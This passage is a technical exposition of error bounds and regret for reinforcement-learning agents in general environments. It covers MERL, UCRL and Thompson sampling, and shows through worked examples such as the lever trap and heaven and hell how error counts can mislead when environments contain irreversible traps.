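If the likelihood ratio of ν to the true environment tends to zero, the agent eventually deletes ν. Otherwise, ν merges with the true environment. Because the list is finite, after some time every hypothesis left on it predicts nearly the same future as the true environment, provided that the agent keeps following its own policy.

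For instance, take a hypothesis under which the machine pays with probability 0.8 on the first three pulls and with the true probability, 0.5, afterwards. Its likelihood ratio to the truth stays fixed after the third pull and cannot be below 0.4³ = 0.064. If these are the only two hypotheses, an agent with z = 0.01 never deletes the false one, but the false one's predictions are correct from the fourth pull on. Hutter mentions a subtler case, in which the false hypothesis gives a slightly different probability at every step and approaches the true one. A learner that always selects a single best hypothesis may then switch between the two forever, which does no harm because their predictions become indistinguishable.

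Predictions that agree lead to values that agree. If d is the total variation distance between ν and the truth under policy π, then

|V(π, h; ν) − V(π, h)| ≤ d/(1−γ),

because no discounted sum of rewards exceeds 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.001 changes the value by at most 0.01.

The remaining hypotheses agree about how much reward the agent's own policy will earn, but they may disagree about every other policy, so this agreement alone does not make the agent's policy a good one. Hutter says his own result on values is weaker than it may appear, because a learner that simply follows the policy with the highest estimated value often fails to explore.

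Optimism closes this gap as it did in the deterministic case. While the true environment is on the list, the hypothesis the agent acts on predicts a value of at least V∗(hₜ), and the remaining hypotheses give nearly the same value for the agent's policy. Sunehag and Hutter again use a composite environment because the most optimistic hypothesis can change from step to step. If the remaining hypotheses' values for the agent's policy always stay within some small η of one another, the argument shows that the policy's true value is at most η + η/(1−γ) below V∗(hₜ), which is 11η for γ = 0.9.

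### Why this gives no error count

The merging theorem shows that the distance tends to zero but gives no rate of convergence, so the proof of Theorem 37 gives no upper bound on the number of ε-errors.

Hutter gives an example with two deterministic hypotheses. The false one predicts ones forever, and the true one predicts n ones followed by zeros. A learner that starts with the false hypothesis is wrong about the infinite future for n steps, and n can be any number. This does not rule out a finite error bound for discounted agents, because the mistake matters to them only in the last few dozen steps before the zeros begin. For a learner that predicts only h steps ahead, Hutter counts at most h errors per false hypothesis, the same pattern as in the deterministic bound.

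Sunehag and Hutter believe an error bound also holds for the agent with the likelihood rule, but the bounds they and their colleagues prove are for agents that delete hypotheses based on different evidence.

### Testing hypotheses by the reward they predict

Lattimore and colleagues prove a sample-complexity bound for an algorithm called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). In a Markov decision process, an agent returns to the same states and can estimate how often each action leads to each next state. MERL can't estimate such frequencies in a general environment, because no history occurs twice, so it instead compares the reward it receives over a period with the reward its hypotheses predicted.

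It takes a tolerance ε, a permitted failure probability δ and a list of N hypotheses, and looks d steps ahead, where

d = ln(8/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 67 steps. The algorithm repeats the following:

1. Compute an optimal policy for each hypothesis. Among these policies, and among all pairs of surviving hypotheses, find the policy and the pair whose predicted values over the next d steps differ most. Call the difference Δ.
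2. If Δ is at most ε/4, take one action of the policy that is optimal for the first hypothesis on the list, and return to step 1.
3. If Δ is greater than ε/4, follow the policy from step 1 for d steps and record the discounted reward R.
4. Add (1−γ)(prediction − R) to the score of the hypothesis that predicted the higher value, and (1−γ)(R − prediction) to the score of the one that predicted the lower value.
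5. Delete a hypothesis if its total score after E tests is at least √(2E ln(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small constant that depends on δ and N.

MERL also keeps separate scores for tests with different sizes of Δ and checks the condition in step 5 only at certain values of E, both for the sake of the proof.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and two hypotheses predict values of 6 and 5 for the same policy, while the true value is 5.2. The first prediction is 0.8 too high, so its hypothesis gains 0.08 per test on average. The second is 0.2 too low, so its hypothesis gains 0.02. MERL chose the most extreme pair of predictions, so the true value lies between them as long as the true environment is on the list. Neither average gain can then be negative, and at least one prediction is wrong by Δ/2 or more.

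If the true environment is one of the pair, its average gain is zero. Over E tests, random gains with an average of zero add up to something on the order of √E, while gains with a positive average b add up to about bE, which eventually exceeds the limit in step 5. MERL can therefore distinguish a biased prediction from chance error, and it keeps the true environment throughout with probability at least 1 − δ/4.

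When Δ is at most ε/4, all survivors predict nearly the same value for each candidate policy, so the agent's choice among them hardly matters. Let ν be the first hypothesis on the list. Replacing μ by ν changes the predicted values of the truly best policy and the policy that is best under ν by at most ε/4 each. The policy that is best under ν is thus at most ε/2 worse than the truly best one over d steps. Later rewards add at most ε/8 to this gap, for a total of at most 5ε/8.

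But a step at which the agent exploits can still be an ε-error, because an exploration phase that is likely to start soon lowers the agent's value now. In an earlier example, a single lost reward produced seven errors in the same way. Most of the difficulty in the proof comes from bounding the number of exploration phases and the number of steps at which one is likely to start soon.

### How large the bound is

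With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-errors that MERL makes is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1−γ)³) × log²( N/(δε(1−γ)) ).

The first factor reflects the time needed to test N hypotheses. A prediction that is wrong by about ε adds about ε(1−γ) to a score on each test. Distinguishing an average of that size from zero takes about 1/(ε(1−γ))² tests, and each test takes about one effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, if we ignore logarithms.

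For N = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 10/(0.01 × 0.001) = 1,000,000, whereas the whole bound in the deterministic case was 414. With δ = 0.05 and the constants and logarithms from the proof, the full bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ errors. An agent taking a million steps per second would need about 120 years to take that many. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the number of errors grows with N, ε and the horizon, but it hardly helps to predict how many errors a particular agent will make.

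To compare the two cases, it helps to write the tolerance as a fraction c of the highest possible value, so that ε = c/(1−γ). The deterministic bound becomes

(N − 1) × ln(1/c) / (1−γ),

and the first factor of MERL's bound becomes

N × (1/c²) / (1−γ).

Both bounds grow in proportion to the horizon and essentially in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Apart from constants and other logarithmic factors, they differ only in how they depend on the tolerance c: the deterministic bound has a factor of ln(1/c), and the stochastic bound has 1/c². At a tolerance of 1%, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. Halving the tolerance adds about 0.7 to the first and quadruples the second.

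No algorithm can do much better on every class. Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound of the order of N/(ε²(1−γ)³) × log(1/δ), using the earlier class in which one of N actions is slightly better than the others. Choosing an action in this class is like betting on a return of up to 1/(1−γ), and the best action raises the chance of a good outcome by about ε(1−γ). With the numbers above, the agent has to distinguish, say, a 51% chance from a 50% chance. That takes about 10,000 attempts at each of the ten actions, and each attempt lasts about ten steps, so the total is again about a million steps.

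### An optimistic version

MERL investigates any large disagreement between its hypotheses, even about options that cannot be the best. To avoid this, Sunehag and Hutter combine its elimination rule with an optimistic choice of action. Their agent takes the action with the highest value that any of its hypotheses predicts, and it tests the hypotheses only when their predicted values for that action differ by more than ε/4.

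They prove that this agent makes at most about N/ε² × log²(1/δ) errors, up to further logarithmic factors, but only for γ = 0 (Theorem 41). An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward. It avoids an ε-error whenever its hypotheses roughly agree about the action it is about to take, so the proof doesn't have to deal with plans or with the delayed consequences that make general environments difficult. For agents that do plan, Sunehag and Hutter conjectured in 2015 that the optimistic version satisfies the same bound as MERL. They expected this to be even harder to prove than the bound for MERL, which its inventors had designed with a proof in mind.

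### Infinite classes

Many natural classes of hypotheses are infinite. For example, if a machine pays out with an unknown probability θ, there is one hypothesis for every θ between 0 and 1. The error bounds still apply to such a class if a finite set of hypotheses can represent the whole class.

Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between the values they give to any policy from any history. A ball of radius ε contains all environments within distance ε of its center. If the class is compact under this distance, finitely many such balls cover it for every ε > 0. In the machine example with γ = 0.9, the value of using the machine forever is 10θ. A ball of radius 0.1 covers a range of 0.02 in θ, so 50 balls are enough.

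Running the finite algorithm on the centers would be risky, because the true environment is usually not one of them. If θ is 0.505 and the nearest center is 0.5, enough evidence will eventually count against that center. The modified MERL instead keeps a score for each ball. It adds only the smallest error that any environment in the ball would have made, so the score of a ball containing the true environment never grows by more than the true environment's own score would. The bound then holds with N as the number of balls, but only for errors larger than 2ε.

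Sunehag and Hutter (2012) solve the same problem for the likelihood rule by keeping every environment within a certain radius of one that passes the test. The radius shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates. If it shrinks slowly enough to keep the true environment with probability p, and the class meets a further technical condition, the agent eventually becomes near-optimal with probability p. As with finite classes, they give no error count for the stochastic case.

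With ten machines that pay out independently, each with its own unknown θ, the cover needs 50¹⁰ balls, or about 10¹⁷. MERL's bound is proportional to this number, even though an agent could learn about each machine separately.

For classes that are not compact, there may be no bound. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.5. Under hypothesis k, for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the right one gives a reward of 0 on the first k pulls and 1 on every pull after that. Any two of these environments are at least 1 apart when γ = 0.9, so no finite number of small balls covers them.

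An agent that gives up on the right lever for good after m unrewarded pulls makes infinitely many errors under hypothesis m (or under hypothesis 1 if it never tries the lever), because it could soon have obtained a lasting reward of 1. An agent that never gives up makes only finitely many errors under each hypothesis. But for any ε below 0.5, all except the last seven of its unrewarded pulls are errors, so the number of errors grows with k and no single bound holds for every hypothesis.

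Lattimore and colleagues mention the more extreme case of a class containing all environments. For any agent, this class includes an environment that makes that agent err infinitely often. They add that the class of all computable environments has no finite bound either.

### Bounds for Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process with S states and A actions has only SA state-action pairs to learn about. Error bounds for this setting grow with S, while the number of possible environments grows exponentially with S.

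In 2009, Strehl and colleagues gave bounds for two algorithms, R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning. R-MAX must accurately estimate all S²A transition probabilities. Delayed Q-learning stores only one value estimate for each of the SA state-action pairs, so its bound grows more slowly with the number of states, but faster with 1/ε and the horizon. They also proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm makes at least on the order of SA/ε² × ln(S/δ) errors.

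In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) reduced the bound's dependence on the horizon. They analyzed a version of UCRL, an optimistic algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability. When every action has at most two possible next states and the algorithm knows them in advance, their upper bound matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Without these assumptions, the upper bound has an additional factor of S.

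The table below omits constants and logarithms, and uses ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. MERL's row is calculated for only the 10⁴⁰ environments with deterministic transitions from the earlier example, because the stochastic ones would need a separate cover.

| Algorithm | Source | Order of the bound | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL, at most two next states | Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁶ |
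| UCRL, general case | Lattimore and Hutter | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁷ |
| R-MAX | Strehl and colleagues | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Delayed Q-learning | Strehl and colleagues | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹³ |
| MERL | Lattimore and colleagues | N/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10⁴⁵ |

The bound for UCRL with two next states has the same form as MERL's, but with the number of state-action pairs in place of the number of environments. As with laws, one observation is evidence for or against many environments at once.

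Part of the improvement over the older bounds comes from Lattimore and Hutter's use of Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account. Suppose the agent stays in a rewarding state with probability p at each step and otherwise moves to a state without reward. If p is larger than γ, an error in the estimate of p changes the estimated value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much. With γ = 0.9, the agent has to know p to within 0.001 to know the value to within ε = 0.1. A standard inequality that ignores variance requires about 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) visits for this, or a million. But when p is above 0.9, the outcome varies little from one visit to the next, so Bernstein's inequality reduces the number by a factor of 1/(1−γ), to about 100,000.

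## An agent that destroys its own prospects, and environments where none can

An error count measured against V∗(hₜ) can stay low either because the agent acts well or because it falls into a trap early and can make no further errors.

### A lever that ends all reward

In a variant of the ten-door example, only one door gives a reward, and pulling a lever next to the doors permanently ends all reward. The agent's ten hypotheses make different predictions about the doors but the same prediction about the lever. As before, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

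Suppose an agent pulls the lever at the first step. The best achievable value at that step is 10 and the agent's value is 0, so it makes an ε-error. After that no policy can earn anything, so the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value stays at zero, as in the two-door example. Whichever door holds the reward, the agent makes only one error, fewer than the 414 that the bound allows for ten hypotheses. The agent is also strongly asymptotically optimal.

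An agent that searches the doors makes up to nine errors before it finds the rewarding door, and then collects a reward of 1 at every step. The table shows the case where the rewarding door comes last in its search. It also includes an agent that searches the same way but pulls the lever at step 1,000.

| Agent | ε-errors | Reward in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever at step 1 | 1 | 0 |
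| Searches the doors | 9 | 991 |
| Searches the doors, pulls the lever at step 1,000 | 53 | 990 |

All three agents satisfy the finite-error bound, and the one that earns nothing has by far the best count. The agent that waits until step 1,000 has the worst count because its value starts to fall before it pulls the lever. With j steps to go, its value is 10 × 0.9ʲ below the best value, a gap that exceeds 0.1 for the last 44 steps. An agent that is going to destroy its own prospects therefore gets a better count if it does so immediately.

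Weighting the errors by their size does not help. The first agent has a single gap of 10, at the lever. The searching agent's nine gaps range from 6.1 at the first door to 1 at the ninth and add up to about 35.

Sunehag and Hutter conclude that aiming only for the best sample complexity can be a very bad idea. Their own optimistic agent would not pull this lever, since none of its hypotheses predicts any reward for doing so. But it would pull the lever in other cases. Suppose the good door gives only 0.9, and an eleventh hypothesis predicts that the lever gives 1 at every step. That hypothesis predicts a value of 10 and the others predict 9, so the optimistic agent starts by pulling the lever. If the eleventh hypothesis is false, the agent deletes it and never earns anything, yet the theorem still holds and the agent has made only one error.

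### Heaven and hell

In the original lever example, the agent could have known to choose differently, but Sunehag and Hutter also recall an example from Hutter's 2005 book in which it could not. The example has two possible environments and two actions, and only the first action matters. In one environment, a₁ leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and a₂ leads to hell, where it is 0 at every step. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped.

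Let p be the probability with which a policy picks a₁ first. Counting the first step, its expected reward over m steps is pm in the environment where a₁ is right and (1−p)m in the other. A policy that knew the environment would earn m in both. The regrets are therefore

(1−p)m and pm,

which always add up to m. A policy that always picks a₁ has no regret in one environment and loses everything in the other. Tossing a coin gives a regret of m/2 in both. No policy does better than that in its worse environment, so none has low regret in both.

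Yet every policy, including one that learns nothing or acts at random, makes at most one ε-error in either environment. The gap can be positive only at the first step, where it is 10(1−p) or 10p, because the agent's actions make no difference after that. Every agent therefore satisfies the finite-error bound in these environments, so satisfying it is not evidence of anything about the agent.

Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality. They wrote that an agent would count as optimal under both definitions even if its policy "led it to an extremely bad 'hell' state from which it could not escape". They thought learning algorithms could not avoid this problem in environments with such states, and noted that it also affects algorithms with PAC bounds for arbitrary finite Markov decision processes.

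### Whether regret is the better measure

Regret ranks the two agents in the lever example correctly. After 1,000 steps, the agent that pulled the lever at once has a regret of 1,000, and the agent that searched the doors has a regret of 9.

But no useful regret bound holds for general environments, and the heaven and hell environments are the simplest example. Averaging over the agent's uncertainty doesn't help, because if both environments are equally likely, every policy has an expected regret of exactly m/2, so expected regret gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

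The blog post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses heaven and hell as its standard example of a class that is not learnable. It calls a class learnable if one can pick a policy for each discount factor γ such that, as γ approaches 1, the policy's discounted regret tends to zero in every environment in the class. The definition reflects the idea that an agent with a long enough horizon can explore first and exploit later with little overall loss. It only makes sense if regret is measured as a fraction of the highest possible value. In heaven and hell, a policy's regrets in the two environments, measured this way, add up to 1 for every γ, so they cannot both tend to zero.

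The ten-door example with the lever is learnable by this definition, even though it contains a trap. An agent that searches the doors and leaves the lever alone loses at most 1 − γ⁹ of the highest possible value, or about 0.9% for γ = 0.999. It can avoid the trap because its hypotheses agree about which action is fatal. In the heaven and hell example, the fatal action under one hypothesis is the best action under the other, and the agent cannot find out which hypothesis is true without risking the fatal action.

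So an environment can contain a trap and still allow low regret. But most regret bounds assume there are no traps, because that condition is much easier to state than which traps the agent knows how to avoid.

### From few errors to little lost reward

Sunehag and Hutter call an environment safe if the best achievable value is the same after every history that can occur, and they say that error bounds are "directly meaningful" in such an environment. A short calculation shows why, and how much is lost when the condition holds only approximately.

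Assume a deterministic environment, and write Vₜ for the agent's value at step t. The value at one step is the reward at that step plus γ times the value at the next, so rₜ = Vₜ − γVₜ₊₁. Adding this up over n steps gives

r₁ + … + rₙ = (1−γ)(V₁ + … + Vₙ) + γ(V₁ − Vₙ₊₁).

An agent's total reward is thus 1−γ times the sum of its values, apart from a term that does not grow with n. Now let v be the highest value that V∗ takes after any history, and let c be the furthest that any history can lower it, so that V∗(h) is always at least v − c. A rival policy that knows the environment earns at most (1−γ)nv + γv. An agent with L errors has a value of at least v − c − ε at all the other steps. Subtracting one total from the other shows that its regret is at most

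R(n) ≤ (1−γ)n(c + ε) + (1−γ)Lv + 2γv.

For the ten doors without the lever, a finite-error bound does guarantee a minimum reward. Here v = 10 and c = 0, because the rewarding door is always available. Over 1,000 steps the three terms are 10, L and 18. Even an agent that made all 414 errors allowed by the bound would have a regret of at most 442 and would earn at least 558. With nine errors, the limit on regret is 37 and the actual regret is 9.

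The lever raises c from 0 to 10. The first term alone is then 1,010, which is more than the total reward available, so the inequality becomes vacuous.

The term (1−γ)nε, which remains even in a safe environment, covers losses too small to count as errors. Here it is 10 units of reward per thousand steps. Reducing ε makes the term smaller but allows a larger L.

### Environments with a way back

In most environments without traps, the best achievable value still depends on the agent's situation. An agent at the far end of a long corridor is worse off than one already in the right room, and how much worse depends on how long it takes to get back.

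A Markov decision process is **communicating** if, for any two states, some policy gets the agent from one to the other with probability 1. Its **diameter** D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, maximized over all ordered pairs of states. The example of the ten doors with the lever is not communicating, because the agent cannot get back after pulling the lever, so its diameter is infinite.

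**Ergodicity**, as Leike and colleagues use the term, is a stronger requirement because the agent must return to its starting state whatever policy it follows. A building with a room the agent could choose to stay in forever would not be ergodic, even if the door were open. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) use the word more loosely in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, where a Markov decision process is ergodic if the agent can revisit every state after any sequence of actions.

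In a communicating process, the diameter limits the quantity c in the calculation above. Wherever the agent is, it can travel to the best state in D steps on average. Delaying a value of at most 1/(1−γ) by one step costs at most 1, so the trip costs at most D, and c ≤ D. In the long run, an agent with finitely many errors therefore loses at most

(1−γ)(D + ε)

per step. (With random transitions, the same calculation holds for expected rewards.) For D = 20, γ = 0.999 and ε = 1, this is 0.021 per step, or 21 units of reward in a thousand steps. For γ = 0.9 it is more than 2 per step, which is no limit at all when rewards never exceed 1.

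The discount factor matters here because a short-sighted agent may not find it worthwhile to return to a better state, even when it can. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and γ = 1/2. The agent begins in state 2, where staying gives a reward of 2 per step. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, and switching in either direction gives a reward of −10.

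Once an agent has switched to state 1, staying there has a value of 1/(1−½) = 2, while going back has a value of −10 + ½ × 4 = −8. Staying is the better choice, so the agent makes no further errors, but it forever earns 1 unit of reward less per step than it would in the better state, which is one step away. Going back is better only if γ exceeds 11/12, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 12 steps. A diameter of 1 therefore does not prevent this loss when the horizon is too short for the agent to make up for the −10 reward of going back.

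Regret bounds for communicating processes avoid this problem by dropping the discount and aiming at average reward directly. The diameter then appears in the bound itself. For T steps in a process with S states and A actions, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

√(DSAT),

a result that Leike and colleagues cite. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm for undiscounted reward, has an upper bound of the order of DS√(AT), apart from logarithms. With ten states, four actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, these are about 28,000 and 400,000 units of reward, or 0.03 and 0.4 per step. Both grow only as the square root of T, so the loss per step tends to zero.

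Both bounds also grow with the diameter D. At a diameter of 25,000, the lower bound reaches a million, the most reward an agent can collect in a million steps. An agent that needs 25,000 steps to recover from a mistake is not much better off during that time than one in a trap.

The diameter depends on the worst pair of states, even if a sensible agent would never visit one of them. The ten doors with the lever have an infinite diameter, so UCRL2's bound gives no limit on regret there, yet an agent that searches the doors loses only nine units. A finite diameter is therefore sufficient for low regret in a finite process, but not necessary.

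### Environments without states

Ryabko and Hutter wanted a similar condition for general environments, where the agent may never be in the same situation twice. They reasoned that an agent doesn't have to return to an earlier state if it can return to an earlier level of reward. They measure performance by long-run average reward, and call a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if it achieves the best possible average in each one. The agent that pulls the lever fails this test because its average is 0 and the best possible average is 1.

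An environment is **recoverable** if, after any finite history, some policy can still achieve the same long-run average reward (strictly, the same upper limit of the average) as the best policy from the start. This rules out traps, but it allows recovery to take any amount of time. An environment is **value-stable** if the agent can also recover fast enough.

They explain this by comparing two people. Person A has acted arbitrarily for k steps and then learns what the environment is. Person B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if, from any such history, A can catch up with B except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. More exactly, for every history of length k there must be a policy for A such that

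P( B's reward − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε ) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where both rewards are for the n steps after step k. Here d(k, ε)/k tends to zero as k grows, and the probabilities φ(n, ε) have a finite sum over n. The function d is the price of the earlier mistakes, and φ allows for bad luck.

The speed of recovery matters. In a version of the environment where the lever's effect wears off, pulling it at step k stops all reward for k steps. This environment is recoverable because the reward always comes back, but it isn't value-stable because A's loss is as large as k. An agent with an infinite list of hypotheses might keep testing the lever at longer and longer intervals, at steps 10, 100, 10,000 and so on, because the list always contains another hypothesis on which the lever has become useful. If we ignore the search for the door, its average reward climbs to about 0.99 just before the pull at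 step 10,000, then falls to 0.49 by step 20,000. The average drops in the same way after each later pull, so it never settles.

In another version, a pull at step k stops all reward for only √k steps. A pull at step 10,000 loses the agent 100 units, or 1% of what it has collected, and later pulls lose an even smaller share. This environment is value-stable, and the agent's average reward can still approach 1 if it tests occasionally.

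Ryabko and Hutter's two theorems cover these cases. For any countable class of value-stable environments, there is a self-optimizing policy. For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best possible average infinitely often, though it may drop again each time.

In deterministic environments, an agent following the value-stable policy exploits the first hypothesis that fits its experience until its average reward is close to what that hypothesis predicts. To test the next hypothesis that predicts a higher average, it then acts as if that hypothesis were true. If the agent does not get the higher average, its experience has refuted the second hypothesis. If it does, the agent returns to the first hypothesis, tries to get closer to the predicted average than before, and keeps alternating between the two. Because they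 predict different averages, this cannot go on forever, and one of them must fail. Once the agent has settled on the true environment, it continues to test other hypotheses, and value-stability ensures that the share of reward it loses to these tests tends to zero.

Finite ergodic Markov decision processes are value-stable, and Ryabko and Hutter also construct value-stable environments that no finite set of hidden states can describe. For environments where mistakes can be irreversible, they define a worst-case optimal value, the lowest level to which any history can reduce the best achievable average. With the original lever, this value is 0, which every policy achieves, including pulling the lever. The fallback standard therefore rules out no policy in this case.

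### Recoverability and Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues start from asymptotic optimality and ask when it implies low regret. Their agent uses **Thompson sampling**. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates these probabilities with experience. It draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and draws again. They prove that, for any countable class that contains the true environment, the expected gap between V∗(hₜ) and the agent's value tends to zero, as it does for every policy in heaven and hell.

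To get from there to regret, they need an assumption they also call recoverability. It differs from Ryabko and Hutter's in that it uses discounted value. In this definition V∗ is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment is recoverable if

max over π of | E[ V∗(hₜ) under π∗ ] − E[ V∗(hₜ) under π ] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where π∗ is the optimal policy. The formula compares an agent that has acted as badly as possible until step t with one that has acted optimally. If both act optimally from then on, their prospects must become nearly equal as t grows. Unlike ergodicity, this requires nothing of agents that continue to act badly.

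If the environment is recoverable, the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the discount function meets some mild conditions, then R(m)/m tends to zero. The argument resembles the calculation with v and c. Asymptotic optimality brings the agent's value close to the best value achievable from its own history, and recoverability brings that best value close to the best achievable from the optimal policy's history. The agent's value therefore approaches the optimal policy's, and a lemma about discounted sums extends this result to average reward. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its regret grows more slowly than time under these conditions. The theorem gives no rate because the class can be so large that no single rate would hold.

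Leike and colleagues point out that the recoverability assumption is hard to satisfy with a fixed discount factor. For example, a lever might stop all reward for 50 steps whenever the agent pulls it. With γ = 0.9, the rescaled best value just after a pull is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, compared with 1 for an agent that left the lever alone. This difference is the same however late the agent pulls the lever, so the environment does not count as recoverable, even though reward returns after 50 steps.

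The assumption becomes reasonable if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Suppose the reward at step t has the weight e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the effective horizon grow roughly in proportion to √t. Losing 50 steps of reward then lowers the best value by about 22% at step 10,000 and by about 2.5% at step one million, and the loss tends to zero, as required. With a growing horizon, any finite communicating process is recoverable, even if the agent only partly observes the state. But the horizon must grow more slowly than t, or the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

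All the results that guarantee good reward from learning therefore need a horizon that is long compared with the time it takes to recover. Ryabko and Hutter use long-run averages, Leike and colleagues let the horizon grow, and the definition of learnability above lets γ approach 1. Under that definition, every class of finite communicating processes is learnable, including those with partly hidden states.

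Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret if it discounts the future. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing afterwards, another gives 0.6 forever, and the agent cannot leave the room it chooses. With γ = 0.9, the first room is worth about 6.5 and the second is worth 6, so the informed agent chooses the first and never makes an error. After 1,000 steps it has 10 units of reward, while the second room would have given it 600.

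### Reward the agent cannot see

The absence of traps does not ensure good performance if the agent does not find out how much reward it gets. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two hypotheses. The reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad state. The agent has two actions, a₊ and a₋. Under one hypothesis, a₊ always leads to the good state and a₋ to the bad one, and under the other hypothesis the effects are swapped. Every state looks the same to the agent, and it never sees its reward.

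Nothing here is irreversible, because the agent can reach the good state from anywhere in one step. But nothing it observes can help it tell the two hypotheses apart, so it can only guess. As in the heaven and hell example, its regrets under the two hypotheses add up to essentially all the available reward, and the class is unlearnable.

This time the error count does reflect the loss. If the agent always chooses a₊ and the other hypothesis is true, its value is 0 at every step while the best achievable value is 10 (for γ = 0.9), so it makes infinitely many errors. The finite-error theorems don't apply because they assume that each observation includes the reward. If it did here, a single step would show the agent which hypothesis is true.

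Giving the agent the average of the hidden reward over its hypotheses as a visible reward does not solve this problem. Kosoy notes that the substitution leaves the expected total unchanged but changes the regret. Suppose both hypotheses are equally likely, so that the average is always 1/2. The first state in the example gives a reward of 1/2, so an agent that knew the truth would have a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, while any agent that does not know it expects 5. Under the substitute reward, the best possible value is also 5. As with the lever, every policy appears to have no regret because the benchmark has dropped to what the agent can achieve.

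Kosoy's remedy is to restrict the rewards instead, to instrumental reward functions, which depend only on what the agent could observe by interacting with the environment. Kosoy proves that, for any such function, some experiment ends after finitely many steps and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where the experiment began. For example, a robot may have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It sees everything about the balls except what determines its reward, but it can find that out by weighing one.

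With such rewards, Kosoy derives a regret bound for Markov decision processes. As a fraction of the highest possible value, the regret shrinks roughly as the cube root of

(τ + t) × (1−γ),

apart from a logarithm and two factors for the complexity of the possible reward functions. Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment. The other quantity, τ, is the largest difference in value between two starting states as γ approaches 1, and so plays the same part as c in the earlier calculation. If a trap costs the agent some reward at every step forever, τ is infinite and the bound disappears.

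### Deviation regret

Elelimy and colleagues reject the search for environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. They argue that an agent in the real world cannot return to an earlier state, and that if the world has regions the agent cannot leave, a high average reward may only mean that the agent was lucky to end up in a good one. They want to judge an agent by how well it adapts to the situations it actually encounters, without assuming anything about the environment.

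Their measure is **deviation regret**. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one fixed policy throughout. At each step t, take the history the agent has in fact produced, and compare the discounted reward over the next H steps with and without the deviation. The deviation regret after T steps is the average difference:

ρ = (1/T) × Σₜ₌₁ᵀ ( return with the deviation from hₜ − agent's own return from hₜ ).

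An agent does well if this tends to zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set. Ordinary regret, which Elelimy and colleagues call policy regret, instead lets the deviation run from the first step and produce its own history.

In the lever example, let the deviation be "always open the rewarding door", and let H be large. For the agent that pulls the lever at once, the difference is 10 at the first step and 0 from then on, because the deviation also earns nothing after the pull. After 1,000 steps, its deviation regret is 10/1,000 = 0.01. For the agent that fails at nine doors first, the differences are the same nine gaps as before, so its deviation regret is about 0.035. Both regrets tend to zero, but the agent that destroyed its prospects has the lower one at every T from 9 on.

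No deviation can earn more from hₜ than V∗(hₜ), so if H is large enough that later rewards can be ignored, deviation regret is at most the average gap in the definition of weak asymptotic optimality. Any agent that meets that definition also passes the deviation regret test, including every agent in heaven and hell.

Elelimy and colleagues accept that their measure does not rank agents, since two agents with different histories have faced different situations. They defend this with an example in which an agent's first action is an uninformed choice between left and right. Going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, and going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. Ranking agents by total reward would place any agent that went left above even a much better learner that went right, and they see little sense in a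 ranking decided by one uninformed choice.

That is a good defense in heaven and hell, where the first action is also a blind guess. It is much weaker for the lever, because all ten hypotheses predict that pulling it ends the reward. An agent that pulls it has ignored something it knew, and deviation regret does not distinguish this from bad luck.

Elelimy and colleagues also consider the objection that their measure encourages agents to go where nothing can be learned. They answer by letting H grow slowly over time, so that an agent in such a place eventually incurs regret for not leaving. This works when there is a way out. In the example with two states, if rewards within the next H steps count equally, staying in state 1 earns H and switching back earns −10 + 2(H − 1), which is more once H exceeds 12. After the agent pulls the lever, there is no way out for any H, and they would say the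 agent is then doing the best it can in the world it finds itself in.

To estimate deviation regret, the agent has to infer from its own experience what another policy would have earned. The proof that this estimate converges assumes that the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability at every step. If that minimum is 1%, an agent that stays next to the lever will almost certainly pull it within 1,000 steps.

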